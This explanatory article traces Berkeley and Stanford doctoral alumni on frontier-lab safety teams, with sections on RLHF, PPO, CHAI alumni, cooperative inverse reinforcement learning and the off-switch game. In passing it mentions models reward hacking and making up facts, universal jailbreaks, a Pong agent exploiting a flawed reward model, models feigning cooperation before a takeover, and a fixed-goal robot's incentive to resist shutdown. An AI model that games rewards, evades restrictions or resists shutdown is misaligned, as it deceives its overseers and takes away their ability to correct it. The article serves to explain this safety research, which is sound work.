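# Berkeley and Stanford doctoral alumni on the safety and alignment teams of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

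## What is a frontier lab safety team, and who counts as an alumnus?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ researchers to find out how those models could do harm and to prevent it. Some of the best-known people in this work learned to do research as doctoral students or postdocs at the University of California, Berkeley, or Stanford University. It is hard to say how many safety researchers trained at either university, because the number depends on which jobs count as safety jobs and who counts as an alumnus.

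### What safety researchers do all day

*Alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In practice it looks a lot like ordinary machine learning. Someone trains a model, tests it, finds that it cheated, and changes the training. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* mentions a recent project on what the company calls confessions. Researchers train a model to report honestly where its answer to a question fell short, for instance by making up a fact or by exploiting a flaw in the test that scored it (known as reward hacking).

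*Interpretability* is research on what the internal computations of a neural network represent and do. A large network consists of billions of numbers that are set by training, not written by people. Researchers record the network's intermediate values as it runs and look for patterns that correspond to a recognisable concept. Then they strengthen or delete a pattern to see whether the output changes as they predicted. They hope to be able to check a model without relying on its own statements.

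Other staff work on safety evaluation, measuring what a model can do when asked and what it tends to do without direction. Their results can delay a model's development or release. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

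The remaining areas are robustness, meaning how well a model keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs, and oversight of models that act on their own. *OpenAI Safety Team*, a page introducing the OpenAI mentors in the MATS research fellowship, gives examples of both. One project is an automated evaluator that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests for extra permissions. Another is a search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop all its restrictions.

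This work is hard to separate from making models useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Researchers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, so that 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))) is a good estimate of the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B. Then they use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, to push the first model towards answers that score well.

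Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. They wanted a way to give a machine goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Five years later OpenAI used the same approach to turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT. Much the same code can be used for safety or product development, depending on whether the raters reward refusals to help with a bioweapon or well-organised holiday itineraries.

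Goldman (2024) noted in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from people worried about much more powerful future ones. OpenAI has since made this overlap between research on future models and work on current products part of the job. Its Alignment Science staff must get successful techniques into the models it ships, working with product-facing teams to do so. *Hello World*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, calls alignment and safety research "the shared work of many teams".

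Any definition of a safety role is somewhat arbitrary. The most practical one uses the job's stated subject, because anyone can check it against a public biography. A *safety role* is a research job whose stated subject is alignment, interpretability, safety evaluation, robustness to misuse or oversight of models. This excludes someone who tunes a chatbot with RLHF on a product team, even if a colleague on the alignment team runs nearly identical code and is counted. The definition is a bit unfair to the product team, and it surely undercounts the people who do safety work.

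The definition also leaves out policy staff, programme managers and people who work inside a lab for another organisation, which is a new arrangement. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) covers OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to bring in "embedded assessors" from four outside organisations, including Apollo Research. The assessors study OpenAI's models and safety claims, but OpenAI does not employ them.

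### Ten years of reorganisations

OpenAI made its first safety hires in 2016, within a year of its founding. Dario Amodei joined from Google Brain in the middle of that year and led the early work. DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, had its own safety team by the time the two groups wrote their RLHF paper.

The OpenAI group split at the end of 2020. OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. They founded Anthropic in 2021. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding Mira Murati's role to integrate research, product and safety more closely. It gave much the same reason for a reorganisation in 2026.

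OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced the best known of the teams. Its task was to work out within four years how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, and the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI said the team included members of its previous alignment team.

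Two other groups worked alongside Superalignment. Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, joined in 2023 to lead Preparedness, which evaluated catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and models acting with greater autonomy. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, a Russian newspaper article, reports that in December 2023 Safety Systems dealt with misuse of existing models and products, while Superalignment dealt with future superintelligent models.

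Superalignment lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that his researchers had struggled to get computing power, and five sources familiar with the team's work supported his account in Fortune (2024). By August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, had told Goldman that he estimated only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work) were still at the company. He added that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

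OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had a misleading name. Created in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, it promoted the company's stated mission that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Developing methods that make models follow human intent was and still is the job of a different group, which OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* advertises for. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, relayed the story on 12 February. "Mission Alignment" on a CV is therefore not enough to establish a safety role, and one has to look at what the person worked on.

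OpenAI reorganized its safety teams in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wired report that the teams would now report to Mia Glaese, under the new title of VP of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) prints the denial above the original story. In both accounts, senior people in separate groups are responsible for separate risks, and the dispute is over whether that still amounts to a team. OpenAI listed the risks as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, with all the leads reporting to Jain.

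Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which cited the Financial Times. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the departures of Heidecke, Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and cited a Wired report that the alignment teams were also going through a messy reorganisation. Madry, who had left in May, announced in October that he was coming back. He is to work on safety risks with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

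The other two labs have made less news of this kind. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, and in early 2024 the resulting company, Google DeepMind, put its safety groups into one organisation for AI safety and alignment, led by the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan. Anthropic has had separate groups for alignment and interpretability, and a Frontier Red Team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. These descriptions date from 2024 and 2025, and the teams may have changed since, as OpenAI's have in the past.

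Team names are therefore a poor basis for counting alumni. A researcher who joined OpenAI's alignment group in 2022 could have passed through three differently named teams by 2026 while working on the same problem. It is safer to classify people by what they worked on and when.

### How an American doctorate works

A PhD in computer science or statistics at an American university usually takes five or six years. Students take courses for the first year or two, pass a qualifying exam, and spend the rest on research that ends in a dissertation. Many enter straight from a bachelor's degree and earn a master's along the way. The most important person in a student's working life is the advisor, the professor who formally supervises the research and often pays for it from grants. Many students have two advisors, sometimes three, who may be in different departments. Adding up professors' lists of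 former students therefore counts these students more than once.

Students can also stop partway. Those who take a leave of absence suspend their enrolment and may be able to return. MATS, for example, describes Micah Carroll as a member of OpenAI's Safety Systems staff who is on leave from a Berkeley PhD about alignment and AI manipulation. It is hard for outsiders to tell a leave from a permanent departure unless the student returns. Students can still be hired without finishing the degree. OpenAI asks applicants to Alignment Science for strong hands-on experience with large models and does not include a degree in its list of desirable qualities.

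A postdoc is a temporary research job for someone who already has a doctorate, usually in the group of a professor who acts as mentor. It leads to no further degree, and people often take one at a university where they have never studied.

### The Berkeley and Stanford groups

Most of the relevant Berkeley students are in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS). Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) is the umbrella lab for the university's AI faculty and their students. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is much smaller and exists to work on safety. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016. Dragan belongs to both BAIR and CHAI, as does Pieter Abbeel, who works on robotics and deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network to act by rewarding the outcomes of its actions). Several professors in Berkeley's statistics department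 also hold posts in EECS and supervise machine learning students, so a search confined to computer science would miss some people.

Stanford's arrangement is similar. The Stanford AI Lab, which dates from the 1960s, is the umbrella organization. In the Stanford Natural Language Processing (NLP) Group, computer scientists and linguists study how machines handle human language, and did so long before language models became the frontier labs' main product. Stanford Statistics teaches the theory behind learning from data.

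Departments award degrees, but an affiliation with a lab or centre can easily be mistaken for one. The *Our People* page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) includes professors at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. It also lists seven research fellows and gives the doctoral university of six. Only one of those six took his PhD at Berkeley, in political science. The others came from Stanford, Brown, Oxford, Maryland and the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Having worked at CHAI is therefore weak evidence of where someone trained.

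### The counting rule

A *doctoral alumnus* of Berkeley or Stanford is anyone who enrolled in a PhD there, in any department, whether or not they finished. Finished PhDs, unfinished PhDs and postdocs are three separate categories. Undergraduate and master's degrees do not count, but a student who enrolled in a PhD and left with a master's counts as an unfinished PhD. Professors count only where they were once PhD students or postdocs, so teaching at Berkeley does not make Dragan, whose doctorate is from Carnegie Mellon, a Berkeley alumna.

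Adding postdocs to the doctorates would credit two universities with the same training, because a postdoc arrives as a trained researcher. Ben Plaut, for example, wrote his dissertation at Stanford under Ashish Goel and then became a postdoc with Russell at Berkeley's CHAI. A single list of "Berkeley and Stanford people" would either count him twice or leave out one of the two universities. There is still a fair case for treating postdocs more generously, since a researcher with a PhD in another subject may first turn to AI safety as a postdoc, and then the second university did more than the first to send them to a lab.

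The rule changes how Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is classified. He has a bachelor's degree from Stanford, a PhD from Princeton and a postdoc at Stanford, so a casual count would link him to Stanford twice. Under the rule, his bachelor's degree doesn't count, his doctorate is credited to Princeton, and he is linked to Stanford only as a postdoc.

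## How did Berkeley's deep reinforcement learning labs help to staff OpenAI?

OpenAI started with nine researchers and engineers, only one of whom had trained at Berkeley. OpenAI (2015) named them on 11 December 2015 but did not give their degrees, most of which can be found in public biographies. John Schulman was finishing a PhD at Berkeley and Andrej Karpathy one at Stanford. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, had a doctorate from Toronto and had been a postdoc at Stanford for a short time. Trevor Blackwell had a PhD from Harvard. Durk Kingma was working on his at Amsterdam, and Wojciech Zaremba on his at New York University. Greg Brockman, Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata were engineers with no publicly known doctorate. Berkeley and Stanford doctoral students therefore made up two of the nine, or two of the six who had enrolled in a PhD, but these numbers are so small that one different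 hire would have changed the proportions substantially.

The Berkeley connection was stronger among OpenAI's five advisors. Pieter Abbeel ran a robot-learning lab at Berkeley, and Sergey Levine had been a postdoc there before he joined the faculty in 2016. The other three were Yoshua Bengio, Alan Kay and Vishal Sikka. Abbeel and Levine had both earned their doctorates at Stanford, so Berkeley's best-known deep reinforcement learning group was to some extent a Stanford offshoot, which readers would not learn from a table of degrees.

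None of the nine founders had a safety role. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", but it didn't propose a safety team. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In that version OpenAI wanted AI to be as broadly distributed "as is possible safely", but the word "safely" is missing from the version on OpenAI's own site.

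### The people from Abbeel's lab

Schulman came to Berkeley to study neuroscience after a physics degree at Caltech. Students in that programme try out several labs, and his last trial was with Abbeel, whose group worked on helicopter control and towel-folding robots. He told Kara Manke of Berkeley News in 2023 that he was soon spending all his time there and asked to move to EECS. The group wanted to automate surgical stitching but had no surgical robot, so one early project was getting a two-armed robot called the PR2 to tie knots.

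He began to doubt that this kind of robotics would get far, because each demonstration took so much engineering of its own. Neural networks trained on lots of data were quickly improving computer vision, and he wondered how to do the same for robots. He settled on reinforcement learning. He co-founded OpenAI shortly before finishing his degree, partly because people there could talk about artificial general intelligence without seeming crazy.

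Abbeel followed in 2016. Sutskever announced that Abbeel was taking leave from Berkeley to work full-time at OpenAI, whose founders he had advised since before it existed. They planned to combine reinforcement learning with unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in unlabelled data.

That summer, OpenAI's *Team++* announced the arrival of two of Abbeel's PhD students, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, who had already founded a start-up together. Duan had recently been a teaching assistant on Berkeley's deep reinforcement learning course. The summer visitors could go back to their universities and, in some cases, keep collaborating with OpenAI.

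Jonathan Ho, who arrived in the same group, is harder to classify. OpenAI introduced him as a Stanford PhD student developing a new approach to imitation learning, in which a machine learns by copying demonstrations. He had earlier worked on knot-tying robots with Schulman and Abbeel, and he later finished his doctorate at Berkeley under Abbeel. Under the counting rule, he has an unfinished PhD at Stanford and a finished one at Berkeley. Rein Houthooft, another of the summer visitors, had written papers with Abbeel's group but was a doctoral student at Ghent in Belgium, so he counts for neither university.

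Jie Tang joined OpenAI as a permanent employee. In *Team update*, Brockman wrote that Tang had worked in Abbeel's lab on autonomous helicopters and on programs that played the video game StarCraft, and had then spent almost five years as an engineer at Dropbox. Brockman didn't say whether Tang had been a doctoral student, so the count excludes him. The same post introduced Paul Christiano, a Berkeley PhD student with a background in theoretical computer science who had written extensively about AI safety. Joshua Achiam, a student of Abbeel's, started as an intern in the summer of 2017.

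Abbeel may well have recruited members of his own lab, but OpenAI's welcome posts don't record who approached whom. Schulman was already at OpenAI and had published with several of the newcomers, which could have been enough to attract them.

### Learning from a score

These people knew how to train a neural network from a score alone, when nobody can give it the right answer. At each moment a robot is in some state *s* and picks an action *a*. Its policy, written π(a|s), is the probability that it picks *a* in state *s*, and a neural network computes that probability. A run from start to finish is an episode, τ, which has a total reward R(τ). Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average reward J.

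If p(τ) is the probability of an episode, J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes. Write ∇ for the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a quantity fastest. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p,

∇J = Σ ∇p(τ) R(τ) = Σ p(τ) ∇log p(τ) R(τ).

The expression on the right is an average over episodes, so one can estimate it by letting the robot try things. It gets simpler still. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the world's responses to them, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The world's responses don't depend on the network's weights, so their terms vanish:

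∇J = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇log π(a|s) ],

where E means the average over episodes and the sum runs over the steps of each episode. This is the policy gradient. After a good episode the weights move so as to make all its actions more likely, and after a bad one they move less in that direction, or the opposite way if the reward was negative. The robot doesn't need to know any physics, and nobody has to work out which action was correct.

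Raw policy gradients are very noisy, because a lucky episode reinforces every action the robot took, including the bad ones. Researchers usually replace R(τ) with the advantage *A*, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy normally does from that state. They must also choose how far to move the weights after each batch of episodes. Too large a step can ruin the policy, which then collects useless data for the next step.

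Schulman, Levine, Abbeel and two Berkeley colleagues addressed this in 2015 with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy's probabilities can change in one update. TRPO worked but was complicated, and in July 2017 Schulman and four OpenAI colleagues published a simpler method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). None of the four came from Abbeel's lab, and one, Prafulla Dhariwal, had been an MIT undergraduate when Brockman announced his arrival.

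PPO compares the new policy with the one that collected the data. Let ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s), so that ρ is 1 if nothing has changed and 1.5 if the action has become half as likely again. PPO adjusts the weights to increase

E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ],

where the clip function forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Suppose an action turned out well, with an advantage of 2. Raising its probability by 20% brings the objective from 2 to 2.4, and raising it further gains nothing, so the update has no reason to continue. For an action that turned out badly, the incentive to make it rarer stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Taking the minimum matters when a change has gone the wrong way. If a good action has become less likely, the clip doesn't apply and the update can fix the mistake in full.

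### From robots to chatbots

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in which safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind presented the 2017 version of RLHF, used TRPO from Abbeel's lab to train simulated robots. Christiano was the first author, and none of Abbeel's students were among the co-authors. TRPO was a good method for training a system to maximize a score, and the safety team wanted to learn that score from people.

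In the experiment, people compared clips of a machine's behaviour, each a second or two long. The simulated robots needed about 700 comparisons per task to get close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true score. The Atari games took about 5,500 each, and results were mixed. The system did well at the driving game Enduro but with human feedback never got past the first level of Q*bert. People judged less than 1% of what the machines did.

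In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The task had no existing score, and a formula for a good backflip would have been quite hard to write.

One failure in the paper explains a lot of later practice. When the researchers stopped collecting comparisons early and trained against a fixed reward model, a Pong-playing agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on almost indefinitely. The reward model had been trained on the agent's clumsy early play. Once the agent improved, it met situations that no human had judged, where the predicted reward was wrong.

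For a chatbot the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and an action is the next fragment of a word. Training usually begins with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people, called π₀ below. It then goes as follows:

1. Sample two or more answers to each of many prompts from the model and have people say which they prefer.
2. Train the reward model *r* on these choices. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that *r* gives to each human choice, so it is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one.
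3. Let the chatbot π answer new prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the result is r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).
4. Use PPO to update the chatbot on these penalised scores, then sample fresh answers and repeat.

The penalty deals with the Pong problem. The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people judged, and an answer that the original model would almost never have written is probably outside that range. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely as it was originally, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points of reward. PPO's clip limits only how far the model moves in a single update, so hundreds of small updates can still take it far from π₀.

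The best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β). If two answers were equally likely at first and their rewards differ by one point, a β of 0.5 makes the higher-reward answer about seven times as likely as the other. The model stays as it was if β is very large, but it can exploit the reward model's mistakes if β is very small.

Schulman told Manke that he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 finished training, after the safety team had moved on from games and robots to summaries of text. He then co-wrote OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022), which applied the four steps to general instructions. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Schulman's reinforcement learning team then built ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November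 2022. Its popularity surprised him because OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4, and the roughly 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested the chatbot had liked it without raving about it.

Labs have since changed where the score comes from. For mathematics and programming, they often use automatic checks, such as whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model this way in 2025, using a variant of PPO called group relative policy optimization. This method samples a group of answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage as its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio but doesn't require training a separate network to predict scores. Google reported in 2025 that it trained Gemini 2.5 on verifiable rewards and on rewards produced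 by other models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should behave, which Claude uses to rank possible answers for training.

Human comparisons are still useful for qualities that no program can check, but they are now one source of reward among several. The leading American labs publish too little for outsiders to know how much each source matters, or whether any lab still runs PPO in its 2017 form.

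### Schulman's nine months in safety

Schulman spent years on this algorithm without having a safety role, and almost all of his time at OpenAI went into general research and products. He took the risks seriously in his conversation with Manke, and said that releasing GPT-4 without safeguards could cause a lot of problems. But he considered it "quite unlikely" that a model would pretend to cooperate and later try to take over. He argued that models were trained only to produce a single message that a human reader would approve of, and had no long-term goals. His point about training is now out of date, since labs train models to carry out long tasks on their own.

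When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI made Schulman the scientific lead for its alignment work. Schulman left for Anthropic in August, saying publicly that he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Goldman (2025) reported on 6 February, in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint*, that he was already leaving Anthropic for a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The two alignment jobs together lasted about nine months.

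Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab with Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. TechCrunch's *Mira Murati’s startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders* reports that Schulman became the company's chief scientist, and that two founders left for OpenAI after Tulloch had gone to Meta.

Schulman seems to have stayed at Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026 the company released its first model with downloadable weights, which its *Inkling* (2026) describes as having 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active at a time. The company says reinforcement learning at scale was part of how it made the model. In September, Patel interviewed Schulman for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) as one of three researchers at "openish companies". Patel's introduction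 doesn't name the companies, but the phrase fits Thinking Machines, and no later move by Schulman is publicly known. He now does general AI research, so he belongs in a history of safety staff but not in a current list of them.

### Achiam and the meaning of a title

Achiam, by contrast, moved from safety research into jobs that are harder to classify. He studied physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida before his Berkeley doctorate, according to Leiphone's *OpenAI权力洗牌*, a Chinese report on his departure from OpenAI. Yicai's *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职*, also in Chinese and about his departure, identifies Abbeel as his advisor and safe exploration as his subject.

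A robot learning by trial and error will try some things that break it or hurt someone, and preventing this is the problem of safe exploration. Constrained policy optimization, a method that Achiam published with Abbeel and two others in 2017, gives the machine a cost to keep down as well as a reward to pursue. Each update looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a fixed limit. Subtracting the cost from the reward would be simpler, but someone would have to decide in advance how much reward to subtract for each collision. The method extends the trust region approach from Schulman's doctoral work.

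Achiam went from intern to full-time employee at OpenAI in December 2017, and his job was safety research, according to techyes' *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*, a copy of a live blog from the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He also wrote *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course with working code, which taught policy gradients and PPO to people without access to a lab like Abbeel's.

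Achiam testified at the trial about a 2018 meeting where Musk talked of building artificial general intelligence at Tesla. Achiam asked whether that would come at the expense of safety, and Musk called him a jackass. Leiphone reports that colleagues, including future founders of Anthropic, later gave him a golden donkey trophy to encourage him to keep being a jackass for safety. The story is decent evidence that his colleagues thought of him as one of the safety people.

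Achiam's safety role is clear for his years of technical research but doubtful after September 2024. Altman made him head of Mission Alignment on 25 September, the day Murati announced her departure, according to Platformer. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* quotes OpenAI's description of the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission. Yicai's reporter wrote that Achiam lost a right to review new products before launch when the team closed in February 2026. That right would mean the job involved more safety work than OpenAI's description suggests. But the claim has no named source, and a team of six or seven that explained the company's mission seems unlikely to have been given that right.

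As chief futurist he studied the effects of AI on society, the economy and international security, which is outside the definition of a safety role. He announced in July 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month, after almost nine years. He gave no particular reason, saying only that the potential of AI was no longer a secret and that he could now pursue the same mission outside a frontier lab.

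### Robots and start-ups

Other people from Abbeel's lab mostly went into robotics or founded companies. Chen and Duan left OpenAI in 2017 and, with Abbeel and another of his students, Tianhao Zhang, started what became Covariant, which makes software for warehouse robots. Amazon hired Abbeel, Chen, Duan and about a quarter of Covariant's staff in 2024. Ho wrote one of the founding papers on diffusion models, the method behind most AI image generators, while he was at Berkeley. He then worked at Google and co-founded the image company Ideogram. Aravind Srinivas, a later student of Abbeel's, worked briefly at OpenAI before he co-founded the search company Perplexity.

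Levine, who stayed closer to robotics, co-founded Physical Intelligence in 2024 to train general-purpose models that control robots. His co-founders included Chelsea Finn, a former student of his and Abbeel's who is now a professor at Stanford. Founders get more press than staff researchers, so well-known cases like these probably exaggerate how many of the two professors' students started companies, and alumni on alignment teams would be easier to miss.

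## Where did the doctoral students of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI go?

Abbeel is also on the faculty of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), but the start-up founders from his lab are not typical of CHAI's students. CHAI keeps a public list of its alumni, so it is possible to count the whole group, not just its famous members. In September 2026 the list had 15 former PhD students, and more of them were at AI safety non-profits than at frontier labs.

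| Destination | Former PhD students on CHAI's list |
|---|---|
| Frontier labs (4) | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind); Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI) |
| Safety non-profits (5) | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI); Lawrence Chan (METR); Daniel Filan (MATS); Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |
| University faculties (3) | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT); Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton); Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
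| Elsewhere (3) | Smitha Milli (Meta); Thanard Kurutach (Cruise); Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

CHAI lists safety roles for only two of the four alumni at the labs. Shah works on technical safety for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Toyer is on OpenAI's model safety team (CHAI, *Sam Toyer*). CHAI lists Dennis only as a researcher and Watkins only as a "member of technical staff", a title that OpenAI gives to researchers and engineers of all kinds.

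Watkins's and Dennis's doctoral work doesn't establish whether they have safety roles. Watkins studied better ways for people to supervise a learning agent, which would suit a safety team. Dennis worked on automatically generating training environments that would prepare an agent for environments it had never seen. That work could lead to safety research or simply to more capable agents. Both count as lab alumni without a confirmed safety role.

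Some of these students were also less closely tied to CHAI than the label implies. Watkins' advisors were Abbeel and Trevor Darrell, so she belongs to Abbeel's lab at least as much as to CHAI. Gates did a doctorate in neuroscience under the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Five of the 15 started their PhDs before the center opened in 2016.

### Students missing from the list

The list is out of date in several places. It still has Kurutach at Cruise, although General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Hadfield-Menell's biography describes his July 2021 start at MIT as upcoming. CHAI also lists 20 current PhD students, seven of whom started in 2019 or 2020, so some have probably left.

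At least two of the 20 now work at labs. Erik Jenner joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*. Micah Carroll, the student on leave from Berkeley, is on OpenAI's safety team, and MATS's *Micah Carroll* lists his interests as deception, oversight and how easily people can monitor a model. CHAI lists Scott Emmons, who has finished his PhD, as an affiliate, not an alumnus. He does safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, according to Foresight Institute's *Scott Emmons*. Cassidy Laidlaw, who started in 2020, has no confirmed job at any of the three labs and is not counted.

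These three bring the total to 18 former or absent students. Seven are at labs, five of them in confirmed safety roles. This probably exaggerates how many CHAI students end up at labs, because someone who joins a famous company is easier to find than someone who doesn't. The 15 on CHAI's own list are the fairer sample. They include nobody at Anthropic, but that means little because the list is so out of date.

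Stuart Russell advised all five students in confirmed safety roles, and Anca Dragan also advised Shah and Carroll. This is partly to be expected, since Russell directs the center. He earned his own doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986.

Alex Turner, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, was a research fellow at CHAI in 2022–23, but he is not counted among its doctoral alumni because he did his PhD at Oregon State. The counting rule links him to Berkeley only as a postdoc. His doctoral work was on how to stop a machine from causing damage that nobody thought to forbid. He proposed penalising the machine for changing its own ability to do other tasks. A robot that wrecks a room while cleaning it becomes less able to do many other jobs, so the penalty discourages the damage even if nobody has listed what the robot must not break.

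### Games with a hidden goal

CHAI's best-known theoretical work is about machines that are uncertain about their objectives. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given, so an agent has no incentive to account for anything its designers left out. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behavior. This isn't quite enough to make a robot helpful, because a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning should learn to bring the person coffee, not to get some for itself.

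Hadfield-Menell and his three advisors, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, turned the problem into a game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and consists of:

- a set S of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each player, A^H and A^R;
- a rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) for the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′, given what both players do;
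- a set Θ of possible preferences, of which the human knows the true one, θ, and the robot does not;
- a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players receive;
- a starting distribution P₀ over states and preferences, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards worth less.

Both players try to maximise the expected sum of γᵗ times the reward at each step *t*. Since they receive the same payoffs, the robot gains nothing by pursuing a goal of its own. Its only difficulty is that it doesn't know θ, and it can learn more about θ by watching, asking or waiting.

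The human's best behaviour changes too. Suppose someone wants to make soup and a robot will help. Tomatoes go into both soup and salad, so a person cooking alone might as well chop them first. If the robot is watching, it is better to get out the stock first because that immediately rules out salad. A robot that expects this kind of teaching can learn more from each move than one that assumes the person is just cooking.

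Finding the best strategies took a lot of computation at first, because the standard method had to consider, at every step, every plan for what the human would do under each possible preference. With five human actions and ten possible preferences, there are 5¹⁰ such plans, or almost ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that avoids this. Because the human already knows θ, the method can work out the human's response separately for each preference and search only over the robot's actions. It also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the larger problems that could now be solved, the human taught the robot through their actions, and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching.

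### The off switch, with numbers

The most famous application is about switching a machine off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether a robot that is unsure of its goal would behave differently. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the human, U. It can bypass the switch and act at once, turn itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to stop it.

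Say a robot assistant is thinking of booking a non-refundable holiday. It gives a 70% chance that its owner would love the trip, worth 40, and a 30% chance that the owner would hate it, worth −60. The three choices are worth:

- book at once: 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10;
- switch off: 0;
- propose and wait, if the owner always judges correctly: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28.

Waiting is worth 18 more than booking, which is the expected loss the owner prevents (0.3 × 60). Even without an instinct for obedience, the robot accepts being switched off, because a press of the button would mean the trip was a bad idea.

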